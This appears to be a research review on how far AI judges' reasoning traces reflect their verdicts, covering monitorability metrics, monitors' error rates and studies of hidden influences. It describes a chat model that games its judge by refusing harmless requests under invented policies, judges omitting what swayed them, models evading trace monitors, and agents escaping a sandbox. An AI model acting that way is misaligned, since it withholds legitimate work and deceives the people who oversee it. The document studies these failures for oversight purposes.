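Cox and colleagues looked for verdicts that exist before a model writes any reasoning. Their main experiments used five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. These models were trained to follow instructions, but not specially trained to reason or to judge. The four yes-or-no tasks still resemble judging. The models had to say whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether an action is socially acceptable, whether a statement about sport is plausible, and whether a conclusion follows from premises about the order of some objects.

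For the removal test, the researchers took 50 correct responses for each model and task and replaced the reasoning with dots. For the alteration test, GPT-5 made small changes to the model's own reasoning so that it implied the opposite answer. The probe read the activations at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", before the model had written anything. It used the direction

w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

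where μ(yes) is the average activation over training questions that the model went on to answer with yes, and μ(no) is the same for no. New questions whose activations point more nearly along w are more likely to get a yes. The researchers measured success by AUC, the chance that a random yes question scores higher than a random no question. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The ranges below cover the five models.

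| Task | Accuracy gain from reasoning, in points | Answers changed by removal | Answers changed by alteration | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | −10.4 to +11.8 | 2–14% | 52–78% | 0.99–1.00 |
| Social acceptability | −1.4 to +2.6 | 0–2% | 10–38% | 0.99–1.00 |
| Sport | +7.4 to +11.2 | 10–52% | 16–54% | 0.81–0.96 |
| Logical deduction | −0.2 to +24.2 | 0–20% | 18–40% | 0.69–0.88 |

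On anachronisms, the probe could predict the answer almost perfectly before the reasoning began, and removing the reasoning seldom changed the answer. Yet misleading reasoning changed more than half of each model's answers. Cox and colleagues describe such an answer as formed early but held "defeasibly", meaning that the model will change it when the written reasoning supports a different one. An experimenter who ran only the alteration test would have concluded that these models depend heavily on their reasoning.

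The result of the removal test also depends on how experimenters remove the reasoning. On logical deduction, Gemma 2 9B was right 89.6% of the time with reasoning and 65.4% when the prompt asked for the answer alone. But replacing its reasoning with dots changed only 20% of its correct answers. Cox and colleagues think the dots condition is easier for the model because the worked examples in the prompt still contain reasoning.

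Cox and colleagues tested whether the direction w affects the answer by steering the model, which means adding a multiple of w to its activations as it wrote. This changed answers more often than steering equally strongly in unrelated directions. However, the steering continued through the final answer, so some of its effect may come from making the word "yes" or "no" more likely at the end. They acknowledge this and leave open whether steering changed an early commitment or acted directly on the answer.

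Steering also changed the written reasons. When judging a statement about the footballer Lionel Messi, a model steered towards "yes" wrote that he is a basketball player and concluded that the statement was plausible. Asked whether "telling on people" is appropriate, a steered model called it whistleblowing, praised it for protecting others and approved of it. Cox and colleagues call this confabulation, meaning that the model invents a premise from which its conclusion follows. In other cases the premises were true but the answer contradicted them. One model wrote that limes are the cheapest fruit and then rejected a statement saying so. An overseer can catch this kind of contradiction from the text alone, but catching a confabulation requires knowing the subject.

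Cox and colleagues take the confabulations as evidence that steering leaves the model's ability to reason intact, but this holds for only some of the output. In a sample of 200 responses that GPT-5 mini classified, 47 were confabulations, 40 had true premises but a conclusion that didn't follow, and 108 had false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow from them. Those 108 look more like damaged reasoning, and responses of that kind became more common as the steering got stronger. The confabulations also come from models that the researchers had steered towards a wrong answer, so they show that a model can invent a justification for an answer it already has, but not how often it does so without steering.

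A thinking judge is usually a reasoning model, and Cox and colleagues tested only one of those, gpt-oss-20b. The probe predicted its answers much less well than the other models' answers, except on anachronisms, where the AUC still exceeded 0.9. Steering affected its answers barely more than a random push did, even on anachronisms. The researchers suggest that reasoning models work out more of the answer in the text, since their training rewards reasoning that leads to correct answers. Alternatively, this method of steering may not work on such models. The researchers also give a reason to expect reasoning models to commit to an answer early. When a model is already confident, deriving the answer again wastes computation, and if its reasoning then goes wrong, it may do better to return to its first answer.

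### When the writing has to do the work

The case that a verdict depends on the written reasoning is strongest when the task is too hard for the model to do without writing. Korbak and colleagues point out that in a Transformer, a result computed in a late layer can reach an early layer again only as text. So if a task needs a longer chain of steps than the model can complete internally, and the model still gets it right reliably, its intermediate results must have passed through the text, and the answer depends on them.

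*When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), by Emmons and other researchers at Google DeepMind, develops this argument by distinguishing reasoning that serves as computation from reasoning that rationalises an answer the model already has. In earlier experiments, models had concealed what influenced them, but the tasks were so easy that the models didn't need to write out their reasoning. When the researchers made the bad behaviour harder, the models had to work it out in the trace, where a monitor could read it. Models could learn to obscure this reasoning, but only with considerable help, such as detailed strategies written by people. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, came to a similar view in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When a clue to the answer was so complicated that a model had to write in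 order to use it, the trace nearly always showed that the model had used it. Both studies tested models on solving problems rather than grading answers.

The 2026 results from Cox and colleagues offer partial support. Averaged by task, the more the reasoning improved accuracy, the worse the probe did, and it did worst on logical deduction. Within logical deduction, though, this relation does not hold. Gemma 2 9B gained most from reasoning, 24 points, yet its answers were the easiest to predict in advance (0.88). Gemma 2 2B gained nothing, and its answers were the hardest to predict (0.69), perhaps because many were guesses, as it was right only 62% of the time. A weak probe is therefore not enough to show that the answer depends on the written reasoning unless accuracy also falls when that reasoning is missing.

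Even where the argument applies and the intermediate results must be somewhere in the text, they may be in a form that a reader can't follow. An influence that needs no working out, such as the expert label, can still be missing from the trace. A stronger judge may also do in its activations what a weaker one has to write down, so the result of a removal test on last year's judge may not hold for this year's.

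### A long proof and two poems

Suppose a judge has to decide whether a 60-line proof is valid. Line 12 allows a quantity x to be zero, and line 41 divides by x. To find the mistake, the judge has to keep track of what each line establishes and check line 41 against line 12. If developers have tested the judge on many valid and flawed proofs, and it separates them well with written reasoning but hardly better than chance without it, then it is using the reasoning to check the proofs. If it writes that x may be zero and later objects to the division, the overseer has good reason to think that this is why it rejected the proof. An experimenter could confirm this by changing the note to say that x can't be zero and seeing whether the judge then accepts the proof. The overseer can also read the two lines to see whether the objection is correct, whatever caused the verdict.

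Now suppose the judge has to choose the better of two poems. It processes both before it writes any reasoning, and the task doesn't require a long chain of intermediate results. A preference could be in place from the start, as the answers about anachronisms and social acceptability apparently were. The judge can then praise one poem's restraint or the other's richness, depending on which it prefers. None of these studies tested judges on poems in this way, but thinking improved verdicts on easy chat only slightly, which suggests that a judge often doesn't need to write in order to compare answers on general quality. The trace may still influence the choice, since models do follow text they don't need, but the overseer has much less reason to assume that it did.

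This is why the trace deserves more weight for the proof than for the poems, but the difference depends on the work the judge has to do, not the subject. If the poems are supposed to be sonnets, the judge may well need to write to count the syllables in each line, and a trace that shows the count is good evidence on that point. But a judge can recognise a famous short proof from memory, and then the trace deserves less weight.

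A judge can also give a verdict on a long proof without checking it. The necessity argument covers only judges that reliably get the answer right, and any judge can write "valid" at the end of a fluent paraphrase. An acceptance therefore needs closer reading than a rejection. The overseer should look for results the judge worked out itself, such as a bound it recomputed or a case it tried, because restating each line and adding that it follows takes no checking. Even a careful check can include decisions that resemble the choice between poems. When the proof appeals to a "well-known" result without a reference, the judge can decide at a glance whether to let it pass, without writing anything down.

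## What an overseer can catch by reading the trace

Suppose a judge is choosing between two answers to a question about how long sunlight takes to reach the Earth. The first answer gives about eight minutes and compares the journey to a long drive. The second gives 18 minutes, is better organised, and includes a made-up claim that an expert wrote it. The judge picks the second. Its trace contains four remarks: the answers disagree about the time, an expert would know, the second answer is well organised, and the first offers no comparison to help a lay reader.

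An overseer who has the question, both answers and the trace can start by checking the trace's claims about the answers. The trace's complaint that the first answer lacks a comparison is false, as anyone can see by rereading that answer. Claims about the world take more work to check, because the overseer has to know the subject or look it up.

The overseer can also look for comparisons that the judge should have made. In the trace, the judge mentions the disagreement about how long sunlight takes to reach Earth but doesn't settle it, although the arithmetic is easy. Light travelling 150 million kilometres at 300,000 kilometres a second takes 500 seconds, or a little over eight minutes. It helps the overseer to list what needs comparing before reading the trace, since the trace will otherwise influence their view of what matters. The judge may have made the comparison in its activations,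 but then the overseer would find no evidence of it in the trace.

Then there are improper reasons. "An expert would know" is one, and spotting it takes no knowledge of astronomy.

Checking the claims and comparisons in a trace is useful even when the trace is unfaithful, because the overseer can repeat a calculation like the one above regardless of what produced the verdict. Looking for improper reasons is less reliable, because finding none is reassuring only if the judge would have written such reasons down.

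### How OpenAI measures what a monitor can catch

OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025) contains 13 evaluations of monitorability across 24 environments. In each evaluation, a monitor, usually another model, reads what the tested model wrote and has to identify something about its behaviour.

In intervention tests, testers change something in the model's situation and check whether the monitor can find evidence of the change in the trace. For a judge, they could swap an expert label between two answers. Process tests use problems with few valid solutions, such as a maths problem that only certain theorems can solve. Human experts list the possible routes, and the monitor has to say which steps the model took. For a judge, testers could use a proof with one known flaw. In outcome-property tests, the monitor has to predict something about the output that testers can measure reliably,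 such as whether a model cheated on a coding task. For a judge, the monitor could predict whether the verdict will flip when the answers change places.

The main score is called g-mean². Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, give it in its simplest form:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

Suppose an expert label swayed 50 of a judge's verdicts and made no difference to another 150. A monitor flags 40 of the 50 and wrongly flags 15 of the 150. Its true positive rate is 0.8 and its true negative rate is 0.9, and its score is the product of the two, 0.72. A monitor that never flags anything would be right about 150 of the 200 verdicts but would score 0, because its true positive rate is 0. Flagging everything also scores 0, and tossing a coin scores about 0.25.

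Testers can't see which verdicts the label swayed. The hypothetical judge with a verdict shift of 18 points picks an answer in 60 of 100 pairs when the answer carries the expert label, so the label must account for at least 18 of those 60 choices, or 30%. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) handles a similar problem by dividing the share of cases that the monitor flags by the smallest share that the intervention must have caused, and capping the score at 1. A monitor that flags 15 of the 60 choices scores 0.25 / 0.30 ≈ 0.83. But a monitor that flags all 60 would get the full score, so testers need a separate check on false alarms.

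Chance can also distort these tests. If testers keep only the questions where a cue seemed to change the answer, some will be included by chance. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which applies OpenAI's released tests to another developer's model, describes how to correct for this by using one set of responses to choose the questions and a fresh set to compute the score.

### Longer reasoning, more training, larger models

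In almost every setting, OpenAI's monitors did much better with the trace than with the model's actions and final outputs alone. Models that reasoned for longer were also easier to monitor. An earlier OpenAI monitor, from March 2025, similarly caught 95% of cheating with the trace and 60% from actions alone.

In the two frontier training runs that OpenAI examined, monitorability rose in the early steps of reinforcement learning and then changed little. Xiong and colleagues found a similar pattern in two small open models trained with rewards for correct answers and proper format, but the gains depended on the training data. Training on mathematics raised g-mean² by 0.11 within the first 300 steps, after which it fell by 0.04. Training on instructions with checkable constraints raised it by 0.17 in the same period and by another 0.03 afterward. One model trained only on science became harder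 to monitor on code. Xiong and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to less varied responses and more attention to the prompt. The gains did not seem to come from answers relying more on the trace.

OpenAI tested how a model's size affects how easily it can be monitored by training a family of models with very different amounts of computation. At the same level of ability, a smaller model that reasons at length was generally easier to monitor than a larger one that reasons briefly. The smaller model also costs more to run, and OpenAI calls this extra cost a "monitorability tax". The company trained each model only once, and one model was well off the trend, so the magnitude of the effect is uncertain.

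Evidence from the newest models is a reason not to rely on the December findings about training. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability from earlier models. The decrease appears at most output lengths, so shorter traces alone don't explain it. OpenAI's safety overview of the model concludes that models of this class could evade its trace monitors under adversarial conditions. That conclusion rests largely on tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, and the risk may be mostly confined to tasks that need little reasoning. An OpenAI study of the change since GPT-5, reported by the Russian business magazine Инк, found that newer models can increasingly solve hard tasks without writing out the intermediate steps.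 If so, there are fewer tasks on which a judge must reason in writing to get the verdict right.

OpenAI's suite does not test models on grading other models' answers, so these findings apply to judges only by analogy. The advantage of longer traces probably carries over, since a judge that writes out more of its comparison gives the overseer more to check. But judges often need little reasoning to compare ordinary chat answers, and monitoring seems weakest on such tasks. The suite's worst result was very low monitorability on Scruples, a sycophancy test built from everyday moral disputes. This test resembles judging, since the model has to give an opinion on a case and may be swayed by what the user wants to hear.

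The advantage of reading traces over reading only final outputs is harder to extend to judges. A judge's final output may be a single letter, so almost any trace is more informative, but the overseer usually has the two answers and could compare them directly. A fair test would give one monitor the question, the answers and the verdict, and give a second monitor the same material plus the trace. No one has tested whether training on verdicts or greater size makes a judge harder to monitor.

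### A chat model that learned to please its judge

A judge can state its reason openly and still be badly wrong. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) from Meta and Yale trained chat models with rewards from reasoning judges. They found that one model learned to earn high scores with useless answers.

The researchers needed a standard of correctness for open-ended requests, so they treated the scores of one judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, as correct by definition, on a scale from 0 to 9. They used this gold-standard judge to train smaller judges from Qwen3 models, then used the smaller judges to train three chat models. At each stage, they could compare the small judge's score with the gold-standard score.

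Some of the small judges learned to give a score without reasoning. The reasoning judges first imitated the gold-standard judge's traces and scores, then went through reinforcement learning with this reward for a valid score:

reward = 1 − (judge's score − gold-standard score)² / 81

A judge that is three points off gets 0.89, and an invalid score gets −1. The researchers found that reinforcement learning helped mainly by reducing badly formatted output, so the judges got most of their skill from imitation.

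The chat models soon got near-maximum scores from the judges that trained them. When those judges didn't reason, the models' gold-standard scores eventually collapsed, a familiar result of models exploiting their judges' weaknesses. Models trained by the larger reasoning judges kept improving on the gold standard, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then rapidly. Based on these scores alone, reasoning judges seemed to have solved the problem of exploitation.

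The researchers then read the answers and found that a chat model based on Llama 3.1 8B had learned to refuse harmless requests. It claimed that a policy forbade the request, invented a policy to match, made its reply appear to end early, and added an assessment that praised the refusal. When a user asked for at least 350 words on habits to change to succeed, the model replied that it couldn't write essays. The gold-standard judge gave this reply a 9. The researchers looked at more than 100 answers and found the same strategy throughout.

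The outputs also fooled a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, where GPT-4.1 compared the model's answers with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash, the Llama model scored 89.6%, just behind OpenAI's o3 and ahead of Gemini 2.5. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. Another Llama model, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. It had learned to restate the user's request with extra requirements that its own answer happened to meet. The other two chat models, trained with the same judges that scored single answers, did not reach this level on the benchmark.

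A judge's agreement with the gold standard on ordinary answers didn't predict how the gold standard would rate chat models trained with that judge. A 14-billion-parameter judge that used written scoring criteria but didn't reason scored 89.7 for agreement, and the 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 89.3. Yet the gold standard's ratings fell for chat models trained with the first and rose for those trained with the second. Reasoning judges that skipped the imitation stage also didn't produce chat models that the gold standard rated highly. Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the gold standard's reasoning is essential. The small judges may have copied the gold standard's blind spots along with its criteria, so that a chat model which fooled one could fool the other. That can't fully explain the result, since GPT-4.1 was fooled too.

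### Would a reader have noticed?

The published trace for the request about habits is short and easy to follow. The gold-standard judge writes as fact that policy disallows the essay, concludes that a refusal is correct, notes that the reply offers alternatives, and gives it a 9. The trace shows no sign of omitted reasoning. The invented policy presumably produced the high score, although the researchers did not rerun the judge without it to check. Of the five premises, disclosure seems to have held and recognition failed.

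An overseer with only the trace would probably have accepted the verdict, because the conclusion follows from the premise. An overseer who also had the request and the reply could look for the source of the policy, and would find it only in the reply, which the model under evaluation wrote. The judge's instructions contain no such rule, and under them a reply crafted to win a high score should count as very poor. Near the end of the trace, the judge writes that there is no adversarial content, but reading the reply is enough to show that this is false.

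GPT-4.1's published judgment fails the same check. The user asked for a Python script that takes screenshots from a video every ten seconds. GPT-4.1 listed the invented formatting rules as the user's own, marked the competing script down for ignoring them, and praised the trained model for including "no extra information". In fact, that model's output was very long, with repeated instructions and self-praise. The judgment is a rationale, not a trace, but it contains enough for a careful reader to reject the verdict.

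The expert label and the invented policy are both claims within the material being judged, and the judge treats both as settled by someone with authority. So an overseer should trace each important premise to its source, rather than accept it just because the reasoning that follows is sound.

An overseer could not realistically have read every trace, because in the longest runs (1,200 steps with batches of 1,024) a judge scored more than a million answers. But late in training the strategy was so common that a sample of 20 traces, read alongside the answers, would almost certainly have included it. Sampling is much less likely to catch a rare error, such as an expert label that sways one verdict in a thousand.

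### Finding the broken step

If no person can read all the traces, another model has to. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) tested how well models do this. They took 450 solutions to maths problems from PRM800K, a dataset in which people marked each step as correct or not, and kept only solutions with no incorrect step. Then they had a language model rewrite one step in the middle of each solution so that it no longer followed from the steps before it.

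In one test, Mittal and Arike gave the model the steps up to and including the rewritten one and had it judge whether that step followed. In another, they gave it the whole solution and had it identify the faulty step or report that there was none. They repeated both tests on the original solutions to count false alarms.

| Reader | Broken step caught | Sound step flagged | Broken solution caught | Right step named | Sound solution flagged |
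|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 89.3% | 57.6% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 88.4% | 55.8% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 94.2% | 68.0% | 40.4% |

The readers checked single steps well but did much worse on whole solutions, which are what an overseer normally has. Multiplying the true positive rate by the true negative rate, as OpenAI's metric does, gives o4-mini a score of 0.82 on single steps and 0.56 on whole solutions. GPT-4.1 drops from 0.73 to 0.40. Most of the drop comes from false alarms, perhaps because a model asked to find a faulty step tends to report one even when there is none.

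False alarms matter a lot when most traces are sound. Suppose 100 of 1,000 traces contain a broken step. At its rates on whole solutions, o4-mini would flag about 94 of the 100 and about 364 of the 900 sound ones. Only about a fifth of its warnings would be right, and a person would have to go through all 458. Asking the model to check one step at a time should help, although even a 10% false alarm rate per step adds up over a long trace.

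Mittal and Arike also deleted steps and asked the same models to score how complete the reasoning was, from 0 to 4. At the highest deletion rate, a typical 13-step solution lost six steps, but the average scores were still between 2.9 and 3.3. GPT-4.1, which could see what was missing, gave an average reference score of 2.17. The exact gap is uncertain because the reference scores come from a model rather than people, and some of the deleted steps may have been easy to fill in. Still, models that miss this much are poorly suited to finding comparisons that a judge never made.

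These results may overstate how well readers can catch errors in judges' traces. The rewritten steps that o4-mini caught contained considerably more mathematical symbols than those it missed, whereas a judge's trace about two chat answers is mostly prose. When o4-mini accepted a bad step, its explanation tended to call the step a valid continuation without checking it. But Mittal and Arike used one prompt for each task, and better prompts might improve the scores.

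The name C2-Faith can also mislead, because Mittal and Arike call a trace faithful if its steps support the answer. Even a reader with a perfect score on the benchmark could not tell whether a judge had chosen the expert's answer first and built the argument afterwards.

### When another model reads the trace

A model that declares a judge's trace sound has given a verdict of its own. The overseer can ask for that model's reasoning too, but then someone has to read that reasoning and decide whether to trust the new verdict. If the only reason to accept a verdict is that its reasoning reads well to another model, adding readers never establishes that the verdict can be trusted.

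The regress can stop if testers trust some reader because of its record rather than because its explanations are convincing. They can plant known errors, as Mittal and Arike did, and measure how many the reader finds. The reader's task can also be narrower than the judge's. Checking whether a policy appears anywhere in the user's request is much easier than deciding whether an essay is good, and a simple text search could do part of the checking.

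Adding readers helps to the extent that they make different mistakes. If two readers each miss 10% of bad traces independently, both miss only 1%, but if they miss the same ones, the second adds nothing. On single steps in C2-Faith, each of the three readers caught about 80% of the rewrites, and their misses overlapped so little that counting a step as broken whenever any reader objected would have caught over 98%, though it would also have combined their false alarms. But those errors weren't generated to fool any particular reader, whereas the Llama model's answers, which training had selected for their effect on a small Qwen3 judge, also fooled larger judges from another company. The three models in Li and colleagues' jury, which unanimously accepted a false security analysis, came from a single developer.

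OpenAI had various models monitor GPT-5 Thinking and found that larger models were generally better monitors, and that reasoning models monitored better when they reasoned for longer. When the monitored model was o4-mini, extra reasoning improved monitoring faster if the monitor could see the trace. These results give some hope that a weaker, trusted model could oversee a stronger, untrusted one, but people find the reasoning of the most capable monitors hardest to check.

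Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes OpenAI's current system, in which probes first look for patterns in a model's activations, reviewer models then examine its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents read the full record and decide whether to involve a person. OpenAI used this system to replay its agents' July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems. However, the replay used a known incident, and an escape leaves evidence in tool use and network traffic. An overseer checking whether a judge favours experts has only the judge's verdicts and whatever it writes.

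When other models screen a judge's traces first, a person sees only the cases they flag. If a reviewer model accepts a policy that the judge invented, nobody is alerted. To find out how often this happens, people have to read a random sample of the unflagged traces alongside the original requests and answers.

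## Evidence that judges leave out what swayed them

A reader can catch an improper reason only if the judge wrote it down. To measure how often judges leave such reasons out, researchers plant cues and check whether the judge's text mentions them. This method comes from work on models that answer questions. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues showed that a chain of thought can rationalise an answer biased by a hidden cue. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025).

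### Hints in exam questions

Chen and colleagues used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They asked each question with and without a hint that pointed to one of the options. If the model switched to the hinted option, the hint was very probably the cause, and the researchers checked the trace for a statement that the model had used it.

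The hints were of six kinds. In the first, the user mentioned that a Stanford professor favoured an option, which closely resembles the expert label in the judging example. The second presented an option as the model's own earlier answer, the third marked the right options in worked examples with a symbol, and the fourth placed the answer in the question's metadata. The last two were improper sources: the code of a grading program, and a message saying that the answer came from unauthorised access to a system.

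Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned using the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1's did in 39%. For the two improper sources, the rates were lower, at 20% for Claude and 29% for DeepSeek-R1. The traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

The researchers also followed a Claude model through reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct results on difficult mathematics and coding problems. The share of traces in which the model admitted using a hint rose early in training, by 63% of its starting value on MMLU and 41% on GPQA, then levelled off at 28% and 20%. In a separate experiment, they rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to exploit the hints on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six training environments they mentioned doing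 so less than 2% of the time.

Outcome training therefore made such admissions somewhat more common, but most influences still went unmentioned. The rates don't transfer directly to judges, which have complete answers to compare and can usually find something in them to write about. That might make it easier for a judge's reasoning to leave out a label that influenced the verdict.

### Counting shifts and mentions

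Marioriyad and colleagues applied this kind of test to AI judges by attaching labels to pairs of answers. Their tables report net shifts in verdicts, although the paper's text describes the measure as the proportion of verdicts that change. If swapping the labels on 100 pairs moved 25 verdicts towards the expert label and 7 away from it, 32% of verdicts would have changed, but the net shift would be 18 points. The published shifts are therefore the minimum proportion of verdicts that changed, and a shift near zero could come from changes in opposite directions that cancel out.

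Their acknowledgement rates aren't directly comparable with the rates for exam questions. Chen and colleagues counted mentions only where the hint had changed the answer, whereas Marioriyad and colleagues counted them across all explanations, including those for verdicts that the label didn't affect, so even a perfectly candid judge would score well below 100%. GPT-4o's verdicts shifted by 18 points when one answer was labelled as coming from an "expert" and the other from an "unknown source". This means that at least 18 of every 100 pairs got a different winner when the labels were swapped. The label must have decided at least one of the two verdicts on each of those pairs, or at least 18 verdicts out of 200. A judge that admitted every such case would have an acknowledgement rate of at least 9%, but GPT-4o's rate was zero.

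The expert label belonged to a family of labels about where an answer came from. The other families gave the date of writing (1950 or 2025) and the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. Six judges saw the labels on 100 pairs of ELI5 answers and 100 pairs of stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. The table gives the verdict shift on stories (in points) and then the acknowledgement rate (in per cent) for four of the judges.

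| Labels on the two stories | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Haiku | Llama 3 70B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written in 2025 / in 1950 | 16 / 0 | 71 / 0 | 14 / 0 | 29 / 5 |
| Human / language model | 16 / 0 | 25 / 0 | 11 / 0 | 25 / 0 |
| Educated / uneducated author | 8 / 1.5 | 65 / 1.5 | 46 / 5.5 | 74 / 13 |
| Old / young author | 8 / 0 | 29 / 0 | 15 / 0 | 20 / 0 |
| Black / white author | 0 / 0 | 4 / 0 | 8 / 0 | 5 / 4 |

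Claude 3 Haiku never mentioned the date when explaining its verdicts on stories, though those verdicts varied with the date enough that a candid judge would have mentioned it in more than a third of its explanations. Gender labels moved verdicts by at most about six points in either direction, with no consistent preference, and no judge mentioned them.

Some judges did mention labels when they compared factual answers. On ELI5, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B mentioned the date in 46% and 57% of their explanations, respectively, and the author's education in 58% and 76%. Despite these mentions, the date still shifted their choices by 37 and 32 points. Qwen3-235B also mentioned ethnicity in 46% of its ELI5 explanations, although ethnicity hardly affected its verdicts. On stories, the date affected its verdicts about as much as on factual answers, but the share of its explanations that mentioned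 the date fell from 57% to 5%. An overseer who had checked this judge on factual questions and come to rely on it to mention labels would have been badly misled about its verdicts on fiction.

Marioriyad and colleagues suggest that open-weight models are more transparent than closed ones. The evidence is thin because it comes from only two of the three open models. The third, Llama 3 70B, mentioned the labels about as rarely as the closed models did.

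With 100 pairs per condition, small shifts are uncertain. On ELI5, GPT-4o preferred answers labelled human over those labelled as a language model's by only six points, no more than the biggest shift from the gender labels. The researchers also don't explain how they counted mentions. Neither problem casts much doubt on the cases where the shift was large and there were almost no mentions.

However, none of the six judges was a thinking model. Marioriyad and colleagues sometimes call the judges' text a chain of thought, but the judges wrote it after choosing, as a brief reason for the choice. They were also told to give the winner's merits, not everything that had influenced them. The results are good evidence that an overseer shouldn't treat a short rationale as a list of influences, but they don't show whether a judge that reasons before choosing would mention the label in its trace.

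### Telling a judge what its verdict will lead to

Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, examined reasoning traces. They asked three judges whether an answer was safe or unsafe and varied only the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the request. The baseline prompt was a single sentence telling the judge that it was a helpful assistant. The other versions added that low-scoring models would be retrained, that they would be permanently withdrawn, or that models with high safety scores would be deployed to millions of users.

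None of this affects whether an answer is safe. The 1,520 answers stayed the same throughout and included good ones, refusals, openly harmful ones, and ambiguous ones with subtle faults. An ambiguous answer might explain which household chemicals react with each other but leave out the safety warnings.

The thinking judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. Given ambiguous answers to requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, it called 33.1% of them unsafe in the baseline and 23.3% when the prompt mentioned deployment. The researchers searched 4,560 of its reasoning traces for words related to retraining, withdrawal, deployment or consequences, and report no matches. They conclude that the framing influences the judge in a way that reading the trace can't reveal.

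The fall is real in their data, but it is this judge's largest shift on the two safety benchmarks. The same deployment message had the opposite effect on WildGuard, another collection of safety prompts. The table gives the percentage of answers that the thinking judge called unsafe.

| Type of answer | HarmBench, baseline | HarmBench, deployment | WildGuard, baseline | WildGuard, deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
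| Good | 9.4 | 8.1 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| Ambiguous | 33.1 | 23.3 | 34.9 | 37.2 |
| Openly harmful | 73.5 | 74.0 | 68.8 | 70.3 |
| Refusal | 1.3 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 4.7 |

On WildGuard, the judge became slightly stricter on all four types of answer. For this judge and message, the eight differences across both benchmarks average about −0.3 points. The paper's summary gives this average as −2.8 points, but that is the average for HarmBench alone. The researchers expected the threat of permanent withdrawal to have the strongest effect, but it lowered the judge's rate on the ambiguous HarmBench answers by only 2.3 points.

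Gupta and colleagues base their general claim of leniency on 72 comparisons, covering three judges, three messages, four types of answer and two benchmarks. They report that 58 showed a shift of zero or below and calculate that this would be very unlikely by chance. Their detailed tables show the judge becoming more lenient in 46 comparisons, not changing in 10 and becoming stricter in 16. An unchanged rate isn't evidence of leniency, and in several of the unchanged comparisons the judge couldn't have become more lenient, because the answers were refusals that it had never called unsafe.

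Even without the unchanged cases, the split of 46 more lenient to 16 stricter is lopsided. But the comparisons aren't independent, because all three messages are measured against the same baseline. If a judge was strict by chance in its baseline run, all three messages would appear to make it more lenient. The pattern also comes mostly from HarmBench, where judges were more lenient in 30 comparisons and stricter in 3, while on WildGuard they were more lenient in 16 and stricter in 13.

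The thinking judge could also give different verdicts on the same answer with an unchanged prompt, because it sampled its words randomly, at a temperature of 0.6. The other two judges ran at temperature zero, where a model always picks its most likely next word. The fall from 33.1% to 23.3% is about 15 of 150 answers. Gupta and colleagues found their five largest shifts significant in paired statistical tests, but they picked those five for their size. Running the baseline twice would have shown how many verdicts change by chance. An equally long but irrelevant message would also have been a useful control, since the baseline prompt was much shorter than the others and didn't say that an evaluation was under way.

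The search for mentions is harder to accept. A keyword search can easily miss a paraphrase, such as a remark that a model might be taken offline. More strangely, this search produced no accidental matches, even though its keywords included "production", "consequence", "permanently" and "shut down". A judge that reasons about thousands of answers to dangerous requests should use some of these words for ordinary reasons, for example when it considers the consequences of following a recipe for a drug. A count of zero suggests that the search may not have worked properly or may not have covered the full traces.

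The number of traces is also unclear. The paper reports 4,560 judgments under the three messages, but the table for this judge covers only about 3,460. Until someone reads a sample of the traces, the zero is weak evidence that the framing never appears in them.

### Traces that discuss the majority

*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) reports that the improper influence sometimes appears explicitly in the judge's trace. The researchers took pairs of answers with a known preference and added a false claim that most people favoured the worse one, such as "90% of people believe option A is better". They compared two thinking judges, DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller Llama model trained to imitate it, with three judges that don't write a separate trace. The figures are each judge's accuracy on four sets of 100 pairs, averaged over three runs.

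| Set of pairs | DeepSeek-R1, no claim | DeepSeek-R1, false majority | DeepSeek-V3, no claim | DeepSeek-V3, false majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emerton (various tasks) | 73% | 37% | 70% | 25% |
| Orca (academic queries) | 71% | 54% | 78% | 42% |
| Python (programming) | 74% | 58% | 75% | 45% |
| Truthy (factual accuracy) | 63% | 50% | 62% | 43% |

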